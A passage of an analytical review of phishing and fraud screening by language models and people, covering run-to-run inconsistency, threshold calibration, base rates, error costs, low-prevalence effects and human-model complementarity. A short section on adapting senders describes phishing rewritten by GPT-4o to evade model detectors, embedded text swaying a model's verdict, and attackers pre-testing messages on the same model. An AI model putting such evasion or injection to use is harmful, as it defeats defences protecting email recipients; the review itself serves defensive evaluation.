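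Consumer chatbots seem less consistent. Bartell (2026), in *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, gave 2,000 human-written emails to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, using the same prompt in each of six runs. ChatGPT processed every email, but its scores and categories were highly inconsistent. Gemini returned partial or malformed answers. Copilot was reliable and accurate on the emails it processed, but it processed fewer. Someone would still have to screen the emails it skipped, and if those were harder, its accuracy would look better than it was.

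Overall scores can hide these changes. If a model gets 50 emails right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, and another 50 the other way round, its accuracy is the same on both days although 100 verdicts have changed. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found this pattern in tools that check add-ons for AI agents. F1 varied little over three runs in 23 of 28 settings, yet two of the detectors often changed their verdicts on individual add-ons. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) reports a standard deviation of at most 0.008 in accuracy and F1 over five runs at a temperature of zero. The researchers take this as evidence of stable performance, but individual verdicts could still have changed between runs.

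In signal-detection terms, randomness between runs adds noise to each message's score. This mostly affects verdicts on messages near the threshold, and it lowers sensitivity by spreading out the scores of both fraudulent and legitimate messages. Averaging several runs removes some of the noise. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score emails from public collections at a nonzero temperature. With one run, a cut-off chosen for few false alarms gave a hit rate of 87.2% and a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. Averaging three runs gave rates of 88.2% and 1.9%, which raised d′ from 2.9 to 3.3. About 71% of the "phishing" in this test was ordinary spam, so the gain on phishing alone could be different.

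### Cut-offs that don't carry over

An office that chooses a cut-off to fix its false-alarm rate may get a higher rate on new emails. Bista and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to score labelled emails and chose the cut-off that flagged 1% of the legitimate ones. The same cut-off flagged 4.0% of new legitimate emails.

Chance is unlikely to explain why Claude exceeded the target false-alarm rate, since the cut-off was set using 1,705 legitimate emails and tested on 3,911. The more likely cause is that Claude returned only 11 different scores. Lowering the cut-off by one score seems to have raised the false-alarm rate from 0.8% to 4.0%, with no option in between. A fine-tuned BERT model (an older and much smaller kind of language model) gave 1,176 different scores and stayed within the target, at 0.8%.

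Bista and colleagues recommend a stricter method called conformal calibration. The office scores a separate set of emails that it knows to be legitimate. For each new email, it counts how many of these scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by the size of the set plus one. It flags the email if the result is 0.01 or less. With a set of 2,000, it flags a new email only if at most 19 legitimate emails scored at least as high. Under this method, Claude's false-alarm rate fell to 0.8%, and its hit rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The method changed the threshold but not the model's ranking of emails.

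The guarantee holds only if new legitimate mail resembles the calibration set. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the Enron archive and tested it on another collection, the false-alarm rate was 2.1%. They advise repeating the calibration after any change to the model or prompt. That could be a lot of work with a commercial service, because the provider decides when to update. While Tuzhykov was studying Tuteliq Detect, new versions came out almost daily. Each version had its own identifier, so customers could tell when their last test was out of date.

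### Messages in other languages

In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (December 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4 of 170 legitimate emails in English (2.4%) and 52 of the same 170 in Bangla (30.6%), so the increase is real for this set. It wrongly flagged 29 in Chinese and 42 in Hindi.

The hit rates are much less certain because each language had only nine phishing emails. Claude caught eight in English and all nine in Bangla. The Bangla result is consistent with a true hit rate of 99%, which would put d′ at 2.8, not far below the 3.2 in English, and would mean that most of the change is in the threshold. It is also consistent with a true rate of 89%, which would put d′ at only 1.7.

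Some of the extra suspicion may have come from the translation. A language model translated the emails, and one of the study's prompts lists grammatical and stylistic irregularities as a sign of phishing, so awkward translations could have made honest emails look fraudulent. Emails written by native speakers would not have this problem. The paper also has some puzzling figures. For example, it reports a hit rate of 87.5% on a set with 20 phishing emails, which would mean catching 17.5 of them in what it describes as a single pass.

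Tuzhykov found no such problem in Ukrainian. The Tuteliq Detect service caught 88.6% of harmful English texts and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. For texts originally written in Ukrainian, the rates were 92.6% and 4.3%. The AUC was 0.975 in both languages, so the service ranked harmful texts above harmless ones equally well in each and probably flagged Ukrainian texts slightly more readily. Among 238 texts tested in both English and Ukrainian translation, it classified four correctly only in English and seven correctly only in Ukrainian.

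Language effects therefore differ between systems, and good results in English don't show how well a model will do in other languages. A company with Bangla-speaking customers needs to test on real Bangla mail that includes enough phishing messages to measure the hit rate.

### Whether stated confidence means anything

Many screening systems ask the model how confident it is, so that a person can check the doubtful cases. This works best if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the emails the model rates as 90% likely to be phishing are in fact phishing.

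The Brier score, one of two measures researchers commonly use, is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an email is phishing and the truth, counted as 1 for phishing and 0 for legitimate mail. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the email is phishing and 0.81 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher groups emails by the model's stated probability of phishing, usually into ten equal ranges, and finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the actual share of phishing. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of emails in each group. Suppose a model gives 100 emails an average probability of 0.95 and 75 of them are phishing, a gap of 0.20. It gives another 100 an average of 0.05 and 10 are phishing, a gap of 0.05. The ECE for all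 200 emails is 0.125.

As *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes, ECE measures only calibration, whereas the Brier score also penalises poor discrimination. If half the emails are phishing, a useless model that gives every email a probability of 0.5 has a perfect ECE of zero.

In 2026, Malik and colleagues measured both of these for Jev and three language models. For comparison, the table also gives the Brier score each model would have had if its confidence in every verdict had equalled its overall accuracy.

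| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.7% | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.181 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 0.218 | 0.232 | 0.198 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that Jev's confidence ratings were the most informative, but all four models would have scored better if they had given every verdict the same confidence. Their ratings may have contained some information about which verdicts were right, but miscalibration lowered their scores more than that information raised them. The models were probably overconfident. For example, only 71% of the emails that Jev flagged were phishing, so a confidence of 95% in those verdicts would have been much too high.

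These results come from one run on one public dataset with undocumented labels, and the models received a few facts about each email instead of its text. With so little information, a well-calibrated model would have reported low confidence most of the time. The models might be better calibrated on full emails, or they might be overconfident whatever the input.

People can be overconfident too, as Canfield's participants were, but an office can correct a model's confidence more easily. It can check how often the model was right at each confidence level and adjust the numbers to match. If the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, it improves calibration without changing sensitivity.

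### Senders who adapt

Fraudsters keep changing their messages and have reason to look for changes that get past the filter. When only the fraudulent messages change, the false-alarm rate stays the same, so any drop in the hit rate is a loss of sensitivity. The matched domains in PhishNChips reduced sensitivity in this way, and simpler changes can too. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o rewrote 189 phishing emails in more professional language. GPT-4o and Grok-3 had caught all the originals, and Claude Sonnet 4 had missed one. After the rewrite, GPT-4o missed 8 and Claude missed 24. Grok-3 still missed none, but it flagged so much legitimate mail that it would be hard to evade.

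Sensitivity can also fall below a service's benchmark result when fraudsters use a writing tool that the benchmark didn't cover. Tuzhykov used Claude and Gemini to write most of the test cases, and Tuteliq Detect caught 93.6% of the harmful texts by Claude and 89.5% of those by Gemini. It caught only 19 of the 28 (67.9%) by Qwen, which Tuzhykov had held back as a check. The Qwen sample is small, but the gap between Claude and Qwen is too large to attribute to chance.

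Adaptation also works on people, as the AI-tailored emails in Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues' experiment showed. Models have an additional weakness because they receive both their instructions and the message as text and don't always distinguish the two. Text that a person would ignore or never see can therefore affect the verdict.

A model's errors also spread further than a person's. Suppose a fraudulent email goes to 1,000 employees, each with a 30% chance of missing it. If they judge independently, about 300 will miss it. If one model with the same miss rate screens all 1,000 inboxes, it will give nearly identical emails nearly identical verdicts, so it will usually either stop the email everywhere or let it through to everyone. The average number of misses is the same, but the worst likely outcome is about 1,000 misses instead of about 300. An attacker with access to the same model could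 also test messages in private and send only one that passes.

If 20 people receive a fraudulent email and each independently has about a 17% chance of reporting it, the rate among employees in the Walmart simulation, there is a 97% chance that at least one reports it. The real chance is lower for a very convincing email, because people tend to fall for the same ones, as Canfield's participants did.

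Using a different model in each office may not help much if they all follow the same instructions. One of the 73 matched-domain emails in PhishNChips asks the recipient to review a vendor agreement, and nine of the eleven models passed it under the domain rule. But changing the prompt can correct a shared error in every office at once, which is much faster than retraining 1,000 employees.

People's verdicts vary too. Some people are far more suspicious than others, and the same person may become less attentive after an hour of sorting email, or more suspicious for a week after a colleague falls for a scam. These changes are harder to detect than changes in a model. An office can run last month's emails through its model again and count the verdicts that differ, but employees shown the same emails again might remember what they decided the first time.

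## How rare fraud is and what each error costs

Researchers often test screeners on sets in which about half the messages are fraudulent, but fraud makes up far less of an ordinary inbox. Even if a screener's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both, its precision (the share of flagged messages that are fraudulent) can be high on the test and very low in the inbox.

### Precision at different base rates

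Suppose that a share p of N messages is fraudulent. This share is the base rate. A reviewer with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F flags HpN fraudulent messages and F(1 − p)N legitimate ones. Precision is the first number divided by the total, and N cancels out:

precision = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and flagged 3.8% of the legitimate mail on a test set split evenly between the two. The table applies those two rates to 100,000 messages.

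| Base rate | Fraudulent messages | Caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 46,850 | 1,900 | 96% |
| 12 in 100 | 12,000 | 11,244 | 3,344 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 937 | 3,762 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 94 | 3,796 | 2.4% |

At 1 in 1,000, the model raises about 40 false alarms for every fraud it catches.

A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by H/F, which is about 25 here. On the balanced test, a flag turns odds of 1 to 1 into 25 to 1. In an inbox with one fraud per thousand messages, it turns odds of 1 to 999 into 25 to 999.

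Small differences in the false-alarm rate therefore matter much more in an inbox than on a balanced test. GPT-5.2's best rates on the same benchmark were 93.4% for detection and 2.0% for false alarms. When half of messages are fraudulent, those rates give a precision of 98%, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 96%. When 1 in 100 is fraudulent, the precision is 32% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for GPT-4o-mini.

Such low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. Even if a classifier caught every fraud and flagged none of the benchmark's 1,000 legitimate emails, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.37%. At that rate, its precision would be only 21% if 1 in 1,000 emails were fraudulent.

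Researchers have found the same problem in related fields. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites, includes benchmarks with base rates from 0.05% to 5%, and all four models tested did worse as phishing became rarer. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than the researchers had expected. They later traced this to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare the target is.

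The right base rate depends on which messages the reviewer screens. Heiding and colleagues use roughly 1% for all email, but that figure comes from a security vendor's statistics page and is only a rough guide. Among the emails that Microsoft's employees reported, the rate was about 12%. At that rate, the formula gives GPT-4o-mini a precision of 77%, but the real figure would probably be lower because reported mail is harder to judge.

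Probabilities need the same correction. Suppose a model is well calibrated on a test in which half the emails are phishing, and it gives an email a 95% chance of being phishing, or odds of 19 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 emails is phishing and nothing else has changed, the odds become 19 to 999, a chance of about 2%.

### The cost-weighted threshold

Low precision isn't always a reason to flag fewer messages. If a missed fraud could empty someone's bank account and a false alarm wastes a minute, 40 false alarms for each fraud caught may be worth accepting.

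The best threshold follows from comparing the expected cost of each verdict. Let P be the probability that a particular message is fraudulent, given everything the reviewer knows about it. Flagging the message costs (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm) on average, and passing it costs P × (cost of a miss). Flagging is cheaper when:

P / (1 − P) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The odds on the left are the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common this evidence is among fraudulent messages than among legitimate ones. Rearranging gives the rule: flag when

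likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A neutral threshold (c = 0) is the point where the evidence is equally common in fraudulent and genuine messages, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If half the messages are fraudulent, this threshold is right when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. At a base rate (p) of 1 in 1,000, (1 − p)/p is 999, so the neutral threshold is right only if a miss is about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

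Under the equal-spread model, the natural log of the likelihood ratio at the threshold equals d′ × c, so dividing the natural log of the cut-off by d′ gives the best c. The next table shows the best settings when 1 in 1,000 messages is fraudulent, for a reviewer with the Nebulon participants' d′ of 1.88 and for one with a d′ of 3.3, like GPT-4o-mini in the example.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag above a likelihood ratio of | d′ = 1.88: hits, false alarms | d′ = 3.3: hits, false alarms |
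|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.3%, almost 0% | 33%, 0.01% |
| 100 | 10 | 39%, 1.5% | 83%, 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 83%, 17% | 95%, 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 98%, 61% | 99%, 17% |

When the errors cost the same, the weaker reviewer should flag almost nothing, because nearly every flag would be a mistake. The figures in that row depend on the far ends of the normal curves, which small tests barely measure, so an office should not use those figures to set a real filter.

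Another approach is to cap the false-alarm rate. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* introduces a score called Safetility, which penalises false-alarm rates above an operational limit. Under this score, only 4 of the 110 model-prompt combinations remained attractive to deploy. A cap is simpler than estimating costs, but any cap implies a view about how much a missed fraud matters.

### Why a recipient, a bank and a mail provider should differ

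The rule is equivalent to flagging a message when its probability of fraud exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed fraud. These costs depend on what happens after the verdict.

A recipient who is about to follow an email's instructions could first spend two minutes checking with the supposed sender. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the check costs $1.15. Phishing victims who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of about $1,100. With those figures, checking is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 1,000.

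A bank that receives payment instructions by email has more at stake. If holding a payment and phoning the customer costs $20, and a fraudulent transfer costs $123,000 (the average loss per complaint about business email compromise), the bank should call whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 6,000. These loss averages come only from people who complained, so they probably overstate a typical loss. Even if losses were half as large, both thresholds would still be very low.

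A mail provider deciding whether to hide a message faces different costs, because most people who receive a phishing email lose nothing. Heiding and colleagues assume in their economic model that a successful phish earns the attacker $136 and that 2.35% of clicks succeed, a rate taken from marketing. With the 12% click rate they measured for ordinary phishing, a missed phishing email costs about 38 cents on average. If hiding a genuine email costs its recipient $1, the provider should hide a message only when it is at least 72% likely to be fraudulent.

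The provider can still act on weaker evidence by taking milder steps, such as displaying a warning. It can therefore set several thresholds on one suspicion score, with a low one for a warning and a high one for removal. Heiding and colleagues likewise note that organisations might raise or lower the cut-off of 50 to suit their tolerance for risk.

### How people respond when fraud is rare

A good filter makes fraud rarer in the messages that reach people, so recipients have to notice something they almost never see. If 1% of incoming mail is phishing and a filter with GPT-4o-mini's error rates removes everything it flags, only about 1 in 1,500 of the remaining emails is phishing.

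Psychologists have studied this problem mainly in visual search, where people look for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a tumour in a scan. Making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of trials had a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. Rarity raised people's threshold for reporting a target by 1.80 standard deviations on average and had no significant effect on their sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.80 may be too high, but the direction was consistent.

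*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested for the same effect in email. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because automation that removes more attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. They also suggest that attackers could exploit it.

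The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. At an attack rate of 1%, each person faced only three attacks, so a single miss lowered that person's hit rate by 33 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for the rarest condition rests on about 33 attacks.

Two later experiments had different results. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that low prevalence can reduce sensitivity to phishing. But their participants detected phishing at close to chance level throughout, so their sensitivity had little room to fall. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the effect with real emails, and more of them, at phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Wei found no significant difference in sensitivity, threshold or miss rate.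 The effect may be weaker for email than for X-rays, or the study may have had too few phishing emails in the low-prevalence conditions to detect it.

Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) varied the share of phishing in people's training emails (25%, 50% or 75%) but kept it at 20% in everyone's test emails. People who had seen more phishing in training caught more of it afterwards but also flagged more legitimate mail, as they would with a lower threshold. A fuller report, *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), also varied the feedback. The frequency of phishing changed how readily people called an email phishing, while the type of feedback changed their sensitivity, or how well they told phishing from legitimate email. Detailed feedback improved sensitivity more than only telling people whether they had been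 right.

A change in threshold is the more likely explanation for most of the effect, given the visual-search results and the training experiments. Sensitivity could also fall if people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Someone who no longer checks where links lead has less evidence, and being more suspicious doesn't make up for that.

It is also sensible for reviewers to raise their threshold when fraud is rarer. Under the cost rule, a reviewer who moves from a set with 50% fraud to one with 1% should require evidence 99 times as strong if the costs of each error stay the same. Missing more fraud is a mistake only if reviewers raise their threshold further than the rule justifies, and none of these email experiments shows whether they do.

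Feedback makes the effect of rarity harder to predict in real inboxes. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they were constantly reminded that targets were rare. Recipients of real email seldom get such feedback. In some experiments where people classify items one at a time without feedback, the effect reverses, and people start to count milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. Reading email partly resembles both kinds of task, so an employee who hasn't seen a phishing email for months might become either complacent or more suspicious of harmless oddities.

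Employers could try to counter complacency with simulated attacks. In visual search, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report a target, and the effect lasted after targets became rare again. Simulated attacks would probably also produce more false alarms in an office, as the extra phishing did in Singh and colleagues' training. They may also achieve little outside the laboratory. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* cites a study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks on phishing.

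Most phishing tests can't reveal an effect of rarity. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* says that its even split of phishing and legitimate emails was unrealistic, but that realistic rates would require participants to judge many more emails. At a base rate of 1%, a participant would have to read 2,000 emails to see 20 phishing ones.

When a language model judges each email in a separate request, earlier emails cannot affect its verdict, so rarity alone should not change its threshold or sensitivity. This is an advantage over people, though the model's precision still falls when phishing is rare. The advantage may disappear if a developer puts many emails into one request, since earlier ones could then influence later verdicts. No known study has varied the share of phishing in such a sequence. The closest evidence is Laubrock's finding that most post-trained models overreacted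 to a stated base rate. That is a reason to apply the cost rule to a model's scores rather than write it into the prompt.

### The price of screening

Heiding and colleagues estimated what it costs to screen 1,000 emails at 2025 prices, assuming a prompt of 287 tokens and an answer of about 300. They then calculated a break-even base rate, above which a model prevents more losses than it costs to run:

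break-even base rate = cost per email / (share of phishing caught × expected loss per phishing email)

Their formula for the expected loss includes the chance that the recipient clicks, but the published break-even rates follow from the other inputs only if every recipient clicks. The last two columns below use the click rates from their own experiment instead.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 emails | Published break-even | If 54% click (AI-written spear phishing) | If 12% click (ordinary phishing) |
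|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $3.36 | 0.69% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $4.17 | 2.56% | 4.7% | 21% |
| Claude Opus | $8.94 | 1.12% | 2.1% | 9.3% |

These rates assume that only 0.6% of clicks lead to a loss. Heiding and colleagues compare their results with the estimate that 1% of email is phishing, and conclude that screening may already pay for itself in some circumstances. After the correction, none of the three models breaks even at 1% if 0.6% of clicks lead to a loss. At their highest estimate, 7.9% of clicks, all three break even for spear phishing. The calculation combines 2025 prices with detection rates from older models, so newer models might do better. An accounts office with $123,000 at risk would break even at a far lower base rate than a household.

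The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can cost more than the model. At a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, 1,000 mostly legitimate emails produce about 38 false alarms. If each wastes one minute at the average US wage, together they cost about $22, while the screening itself costs $3 to $9.

Paying people to read everything would cost much more. The Nebulon participants sorted 169 emails in a little over an hour, so 1,000 emails would take them about six hours and cost roughly $210 at the same wage. Heiding's team took about a minute to check each AI-written email before sending it, even when it needed no changes. At that speed, 1,000 emails would cost about $580. Security analysts who open links and attachments would probably take longer, and many earn more than the average wage.

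Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails a day, 10 of them fraudulent, and uses a model with a hit rate of 93.7% and a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. The model costs $34 to $89 a day and flags about 9 fraudulent emails and 380 legitimate ones. If analysts spend five minutes on each flagged email, the day's review takes 32 hours of work and costs about $1,100, nearly all of it spent on legitimate mail. Halving the false-alarm rate would save about $550 a day, several times what the model costs.

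## When two reviewers' errors complement each other

An office that pays analysts to check a model's verdicts expects the two together to do better than the model alone. Researchers call it complementarity when a pair of reviewers does better than either would alone. Beating only the weaker reviewer proves little. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that people can improve on their unaided accuracy by always following a more accurate AI, but that it is then unclear why a person is involved at all.

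Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, set a harder test, in which a person and a machine together must beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This test also suits an office, because the office could buy a second model instead of hiring an analyst.

### Differences that look like complementarity

Two reviewers can have very different error rates just because their thresholds for flagging a message differ. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people working alone caught 91% of the phishing emails, and 73% of the emails they flagged were phishing. If half the emails were phishing, they flagged about 34% of the legitimate ones. The Nebulon participants missed more fraud but raised far fewer false alarms. The two groups' sensitivity is about the same (a d′ of 1.8 and 1.9), and most of the difference is in the threshold (a c of −0.47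 and +0.28). The groups judged different emails, so the comparison is rough, but either group could probably come close to the other's error rates without a partner, by changing how readily it flags emails.

A gap in average accuracy also doesn't show whether two reviewers' errors complement each other. Suppose a model misjudges 5 of 100 messages and a person misjudges 20. If the person misjudges the same 5 messages as the model, the person can't correct any of the model's errors. If the person judges all 5 correctly, at least one of the two is right about every message, and a referee who always picked the correct judgment when they disagreed would reach 100% accuracy. The averages are the same in both cases, so only a message-by-message comparison can distinguish them.

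### How much a second reviewer can add

Suppose both reviewers give each message a suspicion score, and the scores fit the equal-spread model. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two sensitivities. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of scores within each class, meaning among fraudulent messages only and among legitimate messages only. (Across all messages, any two competent reviewers would correlate, because both give fraud higher scores.) The best combination of the two scores then has this sensitivity:

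d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

To get the best combination, an office would add the two scores, each measured in standard deviations, with weights proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ and d₂ − ρd₁. The table uses a d₁ of 1.9 and a d₂ of 2.5, roughly the values for the Nebulon participants and for GPT-4o in one of the earlier tests. The last column shows how much fraud the best combination catches if it flags 1% of legitimate mail.

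| Correlation (ρ) | d′ of the best combination | d′ of a simple average | Fraud caught by the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.14 | 3.11 | 79% |
| 0.25 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 2.54 | 61% |
| 0.76 | 2.50 | 2.35 | 57% |

The better reviewer alone would catch 57% of fraudulent messages. The second reviewer adds nothing to this when the correlation between their errors is 0.76, the ratio of the two sensitivities (1.9/2.5), because the weaker reviewer's weight is then zero. A simple average does worse than the better reviewer alone when the correlation is above about 0.55.

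The best combination improves again as the correlation between the two reviewers' errors rises above 0.76. The weaker reviewer's weight turns negative, because that reviewer's score now mostly shows which messages look misleading to both, and subtracting it removes some of the shared error. Steyvers and colleagues derived a formula of the same form, in which more correlation also reduces accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the two reviewers' abilities. An office would need to know the correlation very precisely to benefit from this, so in practice a high correlation is a disadvantage.

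Steyvers and colleagues also measured these correlations, by having 145 people and five neural networks sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. The networks were image classifiers, not language models. Scores correlated at about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Mixed pairs did best when the person and the network were about equally accurate. If one was much more accurate, two of that kind beat the mixed pair.

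If these correlations held for email, two people with a d′ of 1.9 each would reach 2.06 together, two models with a d′ of 2.5 each would reach 2.71, and one such person paired with one such model would reach 2.69. The mixed pair would do better than one model alone but slightly worse than two models, even though the person's errors are much less like the model's than a second model's would be. Adding a person to a model therefore helps more than adding a second model only if the person is nearly as accurate as the model or makes very different errors.

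### Combining yes-or-no verdicts

An office often has only the reviewers' verdicts, not their scores. It can then flag a message if either reviewer flags it, or only if both do. The example here uses the Nebulon participants' rates for the person (74.7% hits, 11.2% false alarms) and GPT-4o's for the model (88.9% and 10.0%), and assumes that their errors are independent within each class.

Under the "either" rule, the pair misses a fraud only if both miss it, which happens 0.253 × 0.111 = 2.8% of the time. It clears a legitimate message only if both clear it, 0.888 × 0.900 = 79.9% of the time. The hit rate is therefore 97.2% and the false-alarm rate 20.1%. Under the "both" rule, the hit rate is 0.747 × 0.889 = 66.4% and the false-alarm rate is 0.112 × 0.100 = 1.1%.

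Most of the difference between the pair and the model alone is a change of threshold, which the model could make without the person. If GPT-4o lowered its threshold until it flagged 20.1% of the legitimate mail, it would catch about 95% of the fraud, compared with 97% for the pair. If it flagged only 1.1% of the legitimate mail, it would catch about 59% of the fraud, compared with 66% for the pair. The person helps, but much less than a comparison with the model's original rates would suggest.

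Even that gain depends on the errors being independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two reviewers are wrong together. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the fraud, and r is the correlation between their misses (counting each miss as 1 and each hit as 0), then:

shared misses = m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

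The same formula works for false alarms. The error correlation, r, is the correlation between the two reviewers' verdicts, and it is usually smaller than ρ, the correlation between their underlying scores. For instance, if two reviewers each miss half the fraud, a ρ of 0.5 gives an r of 0.33.

| Reviewer or rule | Error correlation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | 74.7% | 11.2% | 1.88 |
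| Model alone | – | 88.9% | 10.0% | 2.50 |
| Flag if either flags | 0 | 97.2% | 20.1% | 2.75 |
| Flag if both flag | 0 | 66.4% | 1.1% | 2.71 |
| Flag if either flags | 0.3 | 93.1% | 17.2% | 2.43 |
| Flag if both flag | 0.3 | 70.5% | 4.0% | 2.29 |

At an error correlation of 0.3, the "either" and "both" rules are each worse than the model alone with a suitable threshold. The break-even point is about 0.2 for "either" and 0.1 for "both". These correlations are low, so an office should not assume that a second opinion helps just because the two reviewers often disagree.

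Lowering the correlation between two reviewers' errors doesn't always help much. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight language models judge true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts using simple classifiers trained on their internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different developers' families instead of the same family cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. Across individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Accuracy matters too, so a very different partner who makes many more errors can be a bad choice.

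### The argument for pairing people with models

People who recommend that humans and language models screen messages together usually say that the two make different mistakes. For the pair to beat its better member, four things have to be true:

1. Their errors fall largely on different messages.
2. Something shows which of them is right when they disagree.
3. The rule for combining their verdicts uses that information.
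4. Neither becomes worse at the task by working with the other.

An office can choose its own rule, and whether people screen messages less well when they work with a model depends on how the two work together. The first two claims are about the reviewers themselves, so researchers can test both claims by having people and models judge the same messages separately.

### Whether the errors fall on different messages

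No known study reports, message by message, how often people and a language model misjudge the same fraudulent or legitimate messages. The closest phishing study is *Evaluating Human and Machine Confidence in Phishing Email Detection* (Jain, Dhar and colleagues, 2026), which gave people and three conventional classifiers the same 20 ChatGPT-written emails, half of them phishing. The classifiers were logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest, so the results are not direct evidence about language models.

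The majority verdict of the human participants was about as accurate as the tree-based classifiers, whose published scores are consistent with 14 correct answers out of 20. If people also made six errors, the two could have shared anywhere from none to all six, and Jain and colleagues don't report the overlap. They do show that people and classifiers relied on different words. People picked out a wider range, including "verify", "funds", "hours" and "link", while "account" recurred for the classifiers. Jain and colleagues see this as a sign of complementary strengths, but reviewers can use different cues and still fall for the same email, such as a well-made fake invoice that contains neither reviewer's warning signs.

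The errors reported for language models resemble those reported for people. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models missed phishing emails that addressed the recipient by name, mentioned their job and company, and kept a professional tone. Personalised emails also fooled people in Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues' experiment. In *SecureNet* (2024), a language model flagged genuine messages because they were urgent or lacked a personal greeting. Winokur and colleagues counted both features as warning signs, and each extra warning sign in a legitimate email cut people's odds of judging it correctly by about 32%.

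Some errors seem unique to models. The model in *SecureNet* treated emails dated 2002 as suspicious because it mistook them for copied templates. In one test, Claude caught every expert-written phishing email but missed some ordinary ones. These cases show that human and model errors don't overlap completely, but not how much they overlap.

The correlation between human and model errors could be measured on the Nebulon emails, because Winokur and colleagues released all 146 of them with each participant's answers. A researcher would run a language model on the emails and check how often people missed the phishing emails that the model missed. If the model missed 11% of the phishing and the errors were independent, people would miss about 25% of those emails, the same as for phishing in general. With an error correlation of 0.3, they would miss about 62%. The model would miss only about eight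 phishing emails, but 30 people judged each one, so a difference that large would probably be detectable.

The best available data on how human and model errors overlap come from tasks other than fraud screening. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 400 online participants on reading comprehension, factual questions, graduate-level science and spotting deceptive AI assistants. The model was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all items. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been about 15%, and the figures imply an error correlation of roughly 0.3. Part of this correlation arises because some of the tasks were hard for both people and the model, so it could be lower within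 a single task.

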